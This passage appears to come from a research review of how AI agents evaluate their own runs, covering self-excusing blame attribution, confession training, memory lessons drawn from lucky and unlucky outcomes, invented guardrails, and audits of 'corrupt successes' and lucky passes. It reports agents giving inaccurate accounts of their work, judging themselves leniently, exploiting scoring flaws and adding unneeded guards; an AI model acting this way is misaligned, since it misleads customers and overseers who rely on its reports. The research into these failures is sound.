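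In the financial cases, ReTAS still named the wrong cause nearly three times in ten, and its verdict changed with the role 12.4% of the time. On the ambiguous two-agent failures, which it was not trained on, self-excusing changes fell from 29 in 100 for Qwen3-4B before training to 11 in 100 for ReTAS. ReTAS also blamed the agent less often when the other party was a user. That could be a fairer division of blame, but there is no correct answer to check it against.

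The comparison is also weakened because the instructions in these later experiments explicitly cast the model as a defensive executor or a critical observer. Some of the changes that ReTAS learned to avoid may therefore have come from the model playing its assigned role, and a real self-review would not ask it to be defensive.

### Apparent self-excuse that came from position

Arslan's supply chain results at first seemed to be strong evidence that agents excuse themselves. With a different company running each of the six steps, GPT-4.1 Mini agents correctly identified the source of a defect in 37.2% of cases where it was in another company, but in only 6.1% where it was in their own. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 63.8% and 18.5%.

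Position in the chain explains the difference. With one step per company, an agent whose own company is at fault is always at the step where the defect entered. It finds the defect in the material it receives, so it reasonably concludes that someone upstream caused it. An agent further along the chain sees the same fault differently.

To separate the two explanations, Arslan looked at chains in which one company ran all six steps, so there was no other company to blame. Among agents one step after the defect, accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the defect had entered. Dividing the chain among three companies changed accuracy little at matched positions, from 97.7% to 97.6% at one, from 16.4% to 17.3% at another and from 5.4% to 1.6% at a third. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step in 95% of cases, so it was right mainly when the first step was at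 fault, which could mislead an analyst.

This null result doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues. Arslan's software inserted every defect and never passed one agent's output to the next, so no agent had a mistake of its own to excuse. The experiment tested whether agents protect their company, not whether they judge their own work leniently. It also shows how easily records of real incidents could mislead, since an agent that caused a fault often sees different evidence from the agents that discover it. Khullar's and Li's teams avoided that problem by giving the model the same evidence in each condition.

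### When the reviewer reads the agent's verdict

If models are unreliable judges of their own work, an organisation can give the review to a different model. Arslan's experiment shows that the first model's opinion can still determine the result. Each agent's report gave its observations and, in a short clause, named the step it suspected. In runs where no GPT-4.1 Mini agent had named the true source, the auditor, a Qwen3 model, found it in only 4.1% of cases. When the auditor read the original documents for the same runs, it found the source in 60.3%.

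When Arslan then deleted the clause about the suspected step and left the rest of each report unchanged, accuracy in those runs rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. Deleting a wrong suggestion also raised the accuracy of stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by 8.5 to 39.0 percentage points.

But the clause was useful when the agents were right. Deleting it then lowered the Qwen3 auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. Let *w* be the share of runs in which the agents' suggestion is wrong. The average change in accuracy from deleting the clause is

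41.2*w* − 14.7(1 − *w*)

percentage points, which is positive when *w* exceeds about 26%. This threshold applies only to these agents and this auditor. In a second simulation, about software delivery, deleting correct suggestions had no clear cost, because the rest of the record contained enough evidence. An organisation could estimate its own *w* from past runs with known causes. It could also have the reviewer reach a verdict from the trace first and read the agent's explanation afterwards, which would preserve the information, although Arslan did not test that order.

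### Rewarding an honest report

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI has tried to improve a model's account of its own conduct by changing what training rewards. After the model answers, it receives a further request for a confession, an account of whether the answer complied with the letter and spirit of its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that has cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it.

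The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it in situations that encouraged it to make false statements, disobey instructions, misbehave covertly or exploit flaws in the scoring. The model often admitted faults that its main answer had left out.

This approach is promising for lucky successes, because a confession is about compliance and a skipped check is still a breach of instructions even if no harm follows. But a model can only confess to what it recognises as a fault. In the backup folder example, nobody had told the agent to look for a newer copy, so it could honestly report that it had followed every instruction. The reward also depends on whether a grader judges the confession accurate. If the grader excused unchecked deletions that turned out well, training would teach the model to excuse them too.

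Confessions also take place in the conversation where the model did the work, and Khullar and colleagues list them among the methods that implicitly present the work as the reviewer's own. In a test with risky actions from OpenAI's misalignment setting, they again found that models judged less well when rating their own actions. They did not test the model that OpenAI had trained to confess, and that training may reduce the problem. A model that tends to blame itself when talking to users might instead confess to faults it did not commit, so a grader would have to penalise false confessions as strictly as omissions.

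### Varying the result and the author together

None of these experiments varies both the result of an action and its apparent author. Khullar and colleagues changed the apparent author without saying how the action turned out, while the accounts in Li and colleagues' test all ended in failure. So it isn't known whether models judge their own lucky successes more generously than other agents', or whether they excuse or condemn themselves after bad luck.

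A direct test would need four versions of the same run. The action would appear either in the model's own turn or in a new conversation, and it would end either well or badly. If *R* is the average rating of the agent's conduct, the quantity of interest is

(*R*<sub>own, good</sub> − *R*<sub>own, bad</sub>) − (*R*<sub>new, good</sub> − *R*<sub>new, bad</sub>)

The first bracket is the outcome bias when a model reviews its own turn, and the second is the outcome bias in a new conversation. A difference of zero would mean that the two biases simply add up. A negative difference would mean that the result affects a model's judgement less when it reviews its own turn, perhaps because it defends itself after a failure. A positive difference would mean that the result affects its judgement more, which could happen if a model apologises readily once a user reports a loss.

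The experimenters couldn't script the agent's action, because the leniency was weak or absent for most actions that the reviewing model had not produced. They could let the agent act in a simulated system, copy the session just after the deletion, and have the system report intact files in one copy and lost files in the other. They would also need current models, because the newest models in the actor role in these experiments, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from late 2025.

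## Experiments on the lessons AI agents draw from lucky and unlucky runs

Agents that learn by writing lessons change the text the model reads before its next task and leave the model itself unchanged. A bad lesson can therefore keep misleading the agent until someone removes it.

### How a run becomes a lesson

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described an early system that retries a task until it succeeds. After each attempt, a set of tests, a hand-written rule or another model scores the trace. If the attempt failed, the model reads the trace and the score, then writes a short reflection on what it should have done differently. It sees up to three of these reflections on its next attempt. In one simulated household task, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug but couldn't get the lamp to work, and afterwards wrote that it should have looked for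 the lamp first. Its second attempt succeeded.

Reflexion stops as soon as the evaluator passes an attempt, so it writes nothing about a run that ended well, however the agent got there. Shinn and colleagues saw one drawback of this in programming tasks, where the agent wrote its own tests. On MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on a similar collection called HumanEval. Reflexion raised accuracy on HumanEval from 80% to 91%, but lowered it on MBPP from 80% to 77%. When a wrong program passes weak tests, the agent stops looking for mistakes, just as it does after a lucky success, although here the result itself is wrong. The version of Reflexion in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps this design, writing a reflection only after a reward of zero.

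Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, extended the idea to lessons that help with other tasks. Their agent first practises with Reflexion's retries. A model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and also searches batches of successes from different tasks for good habits. The model keeps a list of rules, which it can add to, edit, or vote up or down. A new rule starts with a count of two and is removed when its count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues included the votes because even a successful run can be poor and suggest a misleading rule.

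The ExpeL experiments used only deterministic environments, where the same actions always produce the same result, so if one attempt fails and another succeeds, the agent must have done something differently. In a noisier environment, two attempts could differ only in luck, and a model asked to compare them might still find a "mistake" in the one that failed. ExpeL also shows the agent similar successful runs as examples to imitate, so the agent could end up imitating a run that succeeded by luck.

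ReasoningBank, which Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ReasoningBank*, learns from successes and failures without access to the right answers. It works in five steps:

1. The software finds the most similar earlier task and adds the lessons from it to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent carries out the new task.
3. The same model, now acting as a judge, reads the request and the trace and labels the run a success or a failure.
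4. The model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. After a success, its instructions ask why the run succeeded. After a failure, they ask why it failed and how to prevent that in future.
5. The software adds the new lessons to the store and removes nothing.

The result is introduced at the third step and determines which question the model answers in the fourth. The judge also considers some of the agent's conduct. For example, if a user asks for a shop's most-searched items and the agent never sorted the list by number of searches, the judge's instructions treat the run as a likely failure. But the judge has only two labels, so it can't record that a sound decision failed by chance. The model that writes the lesson then has to explain a failure that the agent's conduct may not have caused.

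On shopping tasks from WebArena, a set of tests on working copies of websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Lessons from failures helped, but most of the gain came from successes, which would make misleading lessons from lucky successes a serious concern.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that the judge was right about the result 72.7% of the time. They simulated judges of different accuracy by flipping some of the true labels at random. The agent's success rate hardly changed between 70% and 90% accuracy, though it was highest with a perfect judge. This is reassuring about labelling errors, but it doesn't resolve the problem of luck, because even a perfect judge would label an unlucky failure a failure.

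### A test with two tools and assigned results

Nakayashiki built 256 synthetic worlds to test whether luck affects an agent's later choices through the lessons it draws. Each world has a recurring task, such as exporting sales records, and two interchangeable tools that cost the same to use. A log gives each tool's record over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of them and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

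Nakayashiki constructed every world so that one more result could not change which tool was better. In a sample world, one export tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's rate to 83.8%, and one more success would raise the other's to 60.6%.

Each world had four scripted previous runs. In each run, the agent read the log and called either the better tool (a good decision) or the worse one (a bad decision). Nakayashiki then assigned the run either a success or a temporary error. A model read the run and wrote lessons from it, using ReasoningBank's released instructions with two small changes to suit the new tasks.

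A new session of the same model then had to name the tool it would call first in the next scheduled run. It saw the full log, a line on which tool the previous run had used and whether it had worked, and one memory note. The note was either the lesson from that run, the lesson the model had written when the same decision led to the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact about the task. As a further control, some sessions received an order to use the worse tool, with no explanation.

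Nakayashiki settled on the analysis before running the experiment, which produced 90,084 usable answers from the 11 models. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool, averaged across the models.

| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With the lesson from the opposite result | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, failed (unlucky failure) | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
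| Worse tool, succeeded (lucky success) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

### Separating the lesson from the bad news

A reader who has just learned that a tool failed might avoid it without any lesson. Nakayashiki therefore used a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the effect of the reported result alone from its effect on readers who also have the lesson. Let *L* be the rate of worse-tool choices with the lesson and *N* the rate with the irrelevant note. After the better tool was used, the measure is

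(*L*<sub>failure</sub> − *L*<sub>success</sub>) − (*N*<sub>failure</sub> − *N*<sub>success</sub>)

= (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

The first bracket compares readers who had a lesson from an unlucky failure with readers who had one from a success. The second makes the same comparison for readers who had the irrelevant note, so only the reported result could affect their choices. The remaining 11.2 points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6) come from adding the lesson.

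The lesson had this effect only in combination with the reported failure. When Nakayashiki gave readers the same lesson but told them the better tool had just succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. One of the lessons that misled a reader suggests why. After a backup tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the alternative in the same run. That can be sensible advice in the middle of a run, but a new session applied it to the start of the next run and began with the less reliable tool because the better one had "just failed".

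Grok 4.7 drew a worse conclusion from a software-build job that failed when its server shut down. It wrote, "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check", and the reader of that lesson then switched to the worse tool. The success rates in the log had made the original decision sound, so the unlucky result led the model to discount good evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 handled a similar failure in a shipping task much better. It described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended the same tool again.

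These examples suggest two ways bad luck can affect the next decision. The model may write a bad lesson, or it may write a reasonable one that its reader applies in the wrong situation. Nakayashiki did not measure how common each was. The experiment also had no note that repeated the failure without advice, so some of the effect may come from reading about the same failure twice.

One such lesson does modest harm in practice. In the sample world, switching tools lowers the chance of success by 23.8 percentage points. If readers switched at the average rate of 11.6%, the next run's chance of success would fall by about 2.8 points. At Qwen 3.8 Max's rate of 39.1%, it would fall by about 9.3 points.

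### Lucky successes had almost no effect

The corresponding calculation for a lucky success compares readers after the worse tool succeeded with readers after it failed:

(0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 percentage points.

Nakayashiki reports an effect of +0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −0.1 to +0.5. This result counts against the worry that an agent will see a careless choice succeed, record it as good practice and repeat it. Even for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the largest estimate, readers chose the worse tool in only 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note. Those 8 cases are weak evidence that a lucky success can sometimes mislead, but they did not meet the standard Nakayashiki had set in advance for detecting an effect.

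The writing instructions may explain part of the difference between the effects of good and bad luck. ReasoningBank's instruction for failures is to explain what went wrong, with a preference for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". This encourages the model to suggest a change even when none is needed. The instruction for successes includes no request for a change. Any lesson that recommends the worse tool also conflicts with the log. In the scripted runs, the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one, so the model had no bad argument to repeat.

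The experiment may also have made bad habits unusually unattractive, because the worse tool cost as much as the better one and had a visibly poor record. An agent that deletes a backup folder without checking for a newer copy saves time, and usually has no log showing how often such deletions lose data. A lesson that recommends skipping the check might therefore be more tempting than one that recommends the worse tool. But this is a guess, and Nakayashiki's result is more direct evidence.

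### Large differences between models

The rates behind the 11.6% average vary widely. The next table gives the share of readers who chose the worse tool after the better one failed through bad luck. It also shows the results of two attempts to improve the writing instructions and, in the last column, the rate with an irrelevant note for comparison.

| Model | ReasoningBank's instructions | With a note on decision quality | Single instruction with a no-change option | Irrelevant note |
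|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
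| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro made just over half of all the choices of the worse tool that followed ReasoningBank's lessons. Nakayashiki classed the first six models in the table as letting bad luck affect their next decision. For the other five, the evidence was strong enough to conclude that the effect was below 10 points, though the small effects for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are probably real.

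A company therefore can't assume that a memory system that works well with one model will work well with another. Each model read lessons it had written itself, so the comparison doesn't show whether the strongest models write better lessons or are better at ignoring bad ones. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from unlucky failures but never chose that tool after reading them. Grok 4.7 chose the worse tool 10.5% of the time, even though none of its lessons mentioned it. Searching for the name of a bad tool would therefore be a poor way to find harmful lessons.

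For some models, testing whether they obey a planted order would not show whether their own lessons can mislead them. When the memory note simply told them to use the worse tool, Kimi K3 never obeyed in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed only four times. Yet lessons they had written themselves after an unlucky failure misled both models.

### When a failure might be a warning

One objection is that switching tools after a failure can be sensible, because a tool that failed last night may still be broken this morning, whatever its record over the past year. In half of the worlds, the log ruled this out by including a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 points in the worlds without that statement, which therefore produced about four fifths of the total.

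The objection therefore applies to most of the effect. Only the 4.2 points are clear errors, because readers in those worlds were told that one failure gave no reason to expect another. In the remaining worlds, switching is harder to call an error. But readers with the irrelevant note had the same log and failure report and almost never switched, so the uncertainty alone was not enough to change their choice.

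A reader might also have taken the lesson as evidence from runs that the log did not cover. Nakayashiki told readers only that the notes came from earlier runs of the task, but the lesson came from the one failure they already knew about. A reader who treated it as further evidence was therefore counting that failure twice. Recording which run a lesson came from might prevent this, though the experiment did not test it.

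### Changing the writing instructions

The first remedy added three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions, telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given the information available beforehand, not to treat a single result as proof either way, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. This lowered the average rate of choosing the worse tool after an unlucky failure from 11.6% to 7.5%.

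The second remedy used the same instruction after successes and failures, and told the model to say if nothing about the task needed to change. The model still read the whole run, including its result. The remedy lowered the rate to 3.1%, but it made two changes at once, so the experiment can't show whether the shared wording or the no-change option mattered more.

The note on decision quality met Nakayashiki's standard for reducing harm in three of the six most affected models, and the single instruction met it in five. Neither met it in Mistral Large 4. Grok 4.7 did better with the note than with the single instruction, so the instruction isn't simply a stronger version of the note.

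The first remedy, a written request that the model judge the decision fairly, may have had limited success partly because it does little about recovery advice that a later reader applies too broadly. In one lesson written under this remedy, Mistral Large 4 described a certain kind of database error as a signal to switch tools immediately, without criticising the original choice of tool. The lesson's reader switched tools at the start of the next run.

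Neither remedy has been tested on a failure that was a real warning. The better tool remained better in every world, so an agent that ignored every failure would have done well. A model that is allowed to answer that nothing needs to change could also overlook a permanently broken tool. Before relying on either remedy, a team would want to know how often the remedy suppresses useful lessons as well as harmful ones.

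The experiment tests only one step in how an agent learns. Each reader saw a single lesson once, had the full log, and named a tool without running it. Readers without a log might rely more heavily on a lesson. If readers had many lessons, the good ones might correct the bad ones, or the bad ones might reinforce each other.

### Errors that accumulate in memory

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes error propagation, in which an old error affects what an agent does, from error reproduction, in which the agent then writes the error into a new lesson. Nakayashiki measured propagation over one step. Reproduction could do more damage because deleting the original lesson would no longer remove the error.

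*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents closely follow the experiences they retrieve, so saving a faulty run can make later runs worse. When the researchers added errors to a driving agent's initial memory, its performance fell rapidly within 500 runs.

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that grade their own answers and store the grades for later use. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. Having a stronger model, GPT-5.4, grade the answers again raised the correlation between the stored grades and the answers' actual correctness only from 0.22 to 0.32, because its mistakes tended to overlap with those of the original grader. Checking the answers against retrieved documents raised the correlation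 to 0.81.

They then tested an agent that turns questions into database queries, and calculated how its errors build up. With no wrong answers in memory, it got 32% of questions wrong. It approved 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. Of 100 new answers, about 24 wrong and 61 right ones would therefore enter its trusted memory, so 28% of that memory would be wrong.

But wrong memories also cause further errors. If *p* is the share of trusted memories that are wrong, the agent's error rate is roughly

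0.32 + 0.38*p*.

When 28% of the trusted memories are wrong, the error rate rises to about 43%. More wrong answers then enter memory, and the share of trusted memories that are wrong rises to about 39%. Repeating the calculation gives about 43%, and the share settles near 45%. In the experiment, Asadolahi and colleagues found that 42% of the trusted memories were wrong, much closer to the predicted 45% than to the 28% expected without feedback.

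Even this flawed memory helped slightly on average, raising the agent's accuracy from 52.4% without memory to 54.0%. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when the software stopped relying on answers that showed signs of error, such as a query that crashed or returned nothing.

This is good evidence that mistakes can spread, but not that lucky successes do, since it comes from wrong answers that the agent had stored as correct. The experiment may well include lucky successes too. A badly written query can return the correct rows because of what happens to be in the database that day. The benchmark compares only the rows, so it would count that query as correct, and the scores wouldn't show whether the agent later repeated the fault.

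*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a more extreme case, in which an agent keeps adding its own conclusions to a store and never deletes any. With frontier-scale models, false records took over the store in 85% of runs, although the researchers had predicted less than half. They caution that their synthetic world shows how bad the problem could become, not how bad it usually is. Models were less likely to copy a false record about something they already knew well. Here too, the problem was false conclusions, not sound conclusions that led to bad results by chance, or careless work that happened to succeed.

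*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing memories of success. Ye, Li and colleagues re-examined ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, an older system that stores procedures only from successful runs. They gave both systems the true result of each run, so a faulty judge could not explain their findings.

With tasks in their usual order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate on WebArena from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. That order starts with easier tasks. In one shuffled order, success fell to 49.8% with ReasoningBank and 49.1% with Agent Workflow Memory, so both systems did worse than an agent with no memory. Results also tended to vary more between repeated runs, because an early chance event could change every lesson that followed.

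The result for Agent Workflow Memory shows that procedures from successful runs can hurt performance. Luck is one possible reason, but Ye and colleagues did not separate sound successes from unsound ones. In ReasoningBank's lessons, they found plausible but useless advice, such as recommending a programming interface to an agent that could only use a web browser. Giving the model clearer information about its tasks and surroundings recovered 31% of the lost performance, so most of the loss remains unexplained.

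### Fixes for failures that never happened

Some agents go beyond writing advice and change the software around them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, tested whether a model would do this when nothing had gone wrong. They showed five models the records of a simple board game and asked them to choose guards, software that blocks or repairs bad moves. Every move in the records was legal and labeled as legal.

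When the games had no unusual pattern, no model added a guard against special-rule violations in 60 runs. When some games happened to include two visits to the same square, models added that guard in 15 of 60 runs, often explaining that the repeated moves probably broke a rule, though the game had no such rule. Repetition does matter in chess, and Wang and colleagues think the models took the idea from familiar board games. GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 cases, so the average is weak evidence about models in general.

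The original instructions described the games as failing and asked for guards that would remove the failures. When the researchers asked only for guards that the records justified, the number of invented fixes fell from 15 to zero. This supports Nakayashiki's suggestion that ReasoningBank's failure instruction leads models to make unnecessary changes. Arslan similarly found that an auditor accepted that a defect existed because it had been told so in its instructions.

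Better wording was not enough to prevent the unnecessary guard when the process ran for several rounds and could only add guards. The guard appeared in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and in 11 after the fourth, even though the instructions were neutral and reported a perfect score. It did no visible damage, so a score that counted only failures gave no reason to remove it. A team that judges its safeguards by whether anything has gone wrong since they were added could keep a useless one for the same reason.

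Wang and colleagues prevented this by accepting a guard only if the model cited a specific failure and a separate check confirmed that the guard would have stopped it. The models then added every guard that was needed and no others. The same rule would be less effective against lessons from bad luck, because the model can cite a real failure that switching tools might have prevented, even though the original choice was still the right one.

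## Audits of AI agent runs that ended well

A successful run has no failure to investigate, so an auditor looking for unsound conduct needs a standard to compare the trace with. Five research teams that published such audits in 2026 faulted from 8% to 83% of the runs they counted. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in the teams' standards rather than in the agents.

Four of the teams used τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench, which simulate customer service. An agent looks up and changes records under a written company policy while a second model plays the customer. The benchmarks score a run mainly by whether the database ends in the correct state.

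### Skipped lookups

Rabinovich and colleagues started from the policy document for τ²-bench's airline. They used ToolGuard, an earlier system that works out which action each rule restricts and then has a model write a short program, called a guard, to enforce the rule. The guard for the 24-hour cancellation rule takes a reservation number, looks up when the customer booked and compares that with the current time. ToolGuard's developers meant it to block forbidden actions before they happen, but for the audit the researchers ran the guards on finished traces:

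1. The software finds an action that changed data, such as a cancellation, and runs the guard for it with the same details.
2. When the guard looks something up, the software searches the earlier part of the trace for the same lookup, or for another that would have given the agent the same information. A list of all the customer's reservations, for instance, also shows the booking time.
3. If the search finds neither, and the final database is correct, the run contains a near miss.

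In the case of the customer who truthfully said that the booking was made that morning, the guard opens the reservation and the search finds that the agent never opened it. The search would find the same thing if the customer had lied. The outcome determines whether a run counts as a near miss or a failure, but it can't affect whether the software finds a skipped check, which is a guarantee few human reviewers could make about their own work.

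The audit covered six models, with 200 runs each. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed data contained a near miss. These 8 to 17 runs per model are too few to show which model is the most careful. In the most common near miss, the agent moved a customer to a new flight without checking that the flight's status was "available". The researchers had added a tool for that lookup because it would be unfair to fault an agent for skipping a check it couldn't make.

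These percentages understate how often successful runs skipped a check, because they are calculated from all runs that changed data, including failed ones. Of Qwen2.5-72b's 200 runs, 144 changed data and about 78 succeeded. About 12 of the successes were near misses, which is 8% of the runs that changed data but about 15% of the successes.

The rate also depends heavily on the code that searches the trace. One researcher hand-labelled about 400 runs from two of the agents and found near misses in 7% of each agent's runs. Claude Sonnet 4's search code agreed with every label. GPT-5.1-Codex's code also caught every near miss, but it overlooked so many genuine lookups that it reported rates of 17% and 20%. The researchers sensibly used the code that matched the labels. A team without hand-labelled runs could easily have published a rate more than twice as high.

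Searching for lookups before a data change suits an airline better than telecom support. There, the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and confirm that it worked, often without changing any record itself. For *PolicyGuide*, two of the authors therefore wrote a checklist for τ²-bench's telecom tasks that includes the order of the steps. They applied it to the successful runs of a GPT-5.4 agent under three kinds of supervision. The published percentages imply these counts:

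| Supervision | Successful runs, out of 160 | Successful runs that met every check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 28 (35%) |
| PolicyGuard, which checks each data-changing action | 88 | 21 (24%) |
| PolicyGuide, which follows the whole procedure and prompts the agent | 142 | 90 (63%) |

PolicyGuard looks slightly better than no supervision when judged by results alone and slightly worse when judged by full compliance, although the compliance difference of seven runs could easily be chance. The team that wrote the checklist also built PolicyGuide, the system that did best, but its members first drafted their versions of the checklist separately and in blinded reviews.

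The standard is strict because a single missed check fails the run. The successful runs without supervision passed 86% of their individual checks on average. If a run faced seven independent checks and passed each with that probability, it would pass all seven only 36% of the time, close to the 35% in the table. A longer policy will therefore produce more faulted runs, even if agents follow each rule just as carefully.

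### Corrupt success

An agent can make every required lookup and still mislead the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, therefore compared what agents read, said and did. Four of their checks look for contradictions:

- between the facts the agent gave the customer and the data its lookups returned
- between what the agent said about the policy and the policy itself
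- between the agent's actions and the policy
- between what the agent said it had done and what it did

Two more checks test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. A run that passes the benchmark but fails any of the six checks is a "corrupt success".

| Agent | Retail: passed / passed without a violation | Airline: passed / passed without a violation |
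|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% / 58% | 60% / 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% / 27% | 48% / 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% / 16% | 40% / 9% |

About 27% of GPT-5's successes and 78% of Mistral-Large-3's in the airline tasks were corrupt, meaning that the agent passed the task but committed violations along the way. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher pass rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking but scored lower once violations were counted.

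In one of GPT-5's runs, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claims to be a Gold member and asks for compensation. The agent looks up her account, which lists her as a regular member. It then transfers the case to a human colleague and writes in the summary that she is a Gold member. The run passes because the database hasn't changed. The search for skipped lookups wouldn't flag it either, because the agent did check her account and changed no data.

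Many corrupt successes had a bad result that the benchmark did not record, which makes them different from lucky successes, where careless work happened to turn out well. Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m., and Mistral-Large-3 quoted a total of $282 when its own lookups implied $542. Customers who relied on those statements would be worse off.

An agent can also pass by luck because of how the benchmark works. In another GPT-5 run, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket because of a family emergency. The agent correctly refuses, and later offers her a new booking that the policy allows. She accepts, but the model playing her ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent can't book anything. The run passes because the database is unchanged. If the agent had made the legitimate booking, the benchmark would have failed it. The agent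 made one real mistake when it tried to transfer her to a human after she had refused a transfer, but this was unrelated to why the run passed.

GPT-5 was also the judge, and it found the fewest violations in its own runs. For each task, it read the policy, the whole conversation and the benchmark's correct answer. Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 airline runs that it had flagged as corrupt successes, and confirmed 124. They checked only flagged runs, so their check can't show how many faults the judge missed. If GPT-5 was lenient towards its own runs, it would have missed faults in them, so its 27% is less certain than the confirmation rate suggests.

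### Breaches that look harmless

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports the highest rate. It introduces AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a model check traces against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect τ²-bench score in 58 of the runs examined, and AgentPex found at least one breach in 48 of those (83%).

Of the 723 recorded violations, 449 broke the same instruction, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude apparently did this in 128 of its 140 runs. If so, at least 46 of the 48 faulted successes must include this breach. The 83% would then mainly measure how often Claude broke a rule about message format.

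Other breaches were more serious. In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first confirming who the customer was. A reviewer can tell serious breaches from minor ones without knowing how the run ended, by asking what harm each could have caused. Writing text next to a tool call will rarely hurt anyone, but skipping an identity check could let a stranger take over an account. AgentPex weights some kinds of rule more heavily than others, but any breach counts toward the 83%.

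AgentPex gave 85 out of 100 to a run in which Claude correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings. It deducted points for remarks such as telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", for combining text with tool calls, and for not reopening the reservations to confirm the cancellations. Reopening them is sensible, because a tool call can fail without an error message. But AgentPex expected that step because a model had predicted it in a plan for the task, so an agent can lose points for not following another model's prediction.

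Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the extracted rules overlap, so an agent can lose points twice for one act. They also acknowledge that developers may stop reading the reports if a tool lists every small lapse alongside the dangerous ones. Human annotators found no false alarms in a spot check of 13 flagged violations, so the breaches seem to be real, but it is difficult to decide which of them matter.

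### Lucky passes in coding

Coding tasks usually come with tests instead of a policy for the agent to follow, so *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) judges conduct by comparing each run with other runs that solved the same problem. The study used 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench problems, and 1,136 of those runs passed the tests.

The software labels each step of a run as exploring, implementing, verifying or organising. It then merges several successful runs on a problem, normally five, into a map of known routes to a solution. It scores each new run out of 100 on how much of a known route the run covers, whether its steps come in a sensible order and how often it backtracks or blindly repeats itself. A passing run that scores below 47 is a "lucky pass", and 122 of the passing runs (10.7%) fell into this category.

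| Kind of lucky pass | Runs | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent repeats similar attempts until one works |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | The agent repairs part of the problem, and the tests don't cover the rest |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent makes a quick fix and stops without testing it |
| Valid alternative | 15 | The agent takes a sound route that the map lacks |
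| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent wanders through the code at great length |

The 19 minimal and unverified runs most resemble the unchecked deletion of a backup folder, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of them. The other kinds depend less on luck. An incomplete fix is a bad result that weak tests missed. In one case of excessive exploration, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix, ran the tests successfully at step 43 and then kept reading files for another 57 steps. This wasted a lot of computing, but the agent had checked its work.

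The valid alternatives arguably don't belong in the count, and without them the rate falls to 9.4%. A narrower count would include only the 57 lucky passes with no verification step, about 5% of all passing runs, but it would leave out any unverified runs that scored 47 or more.

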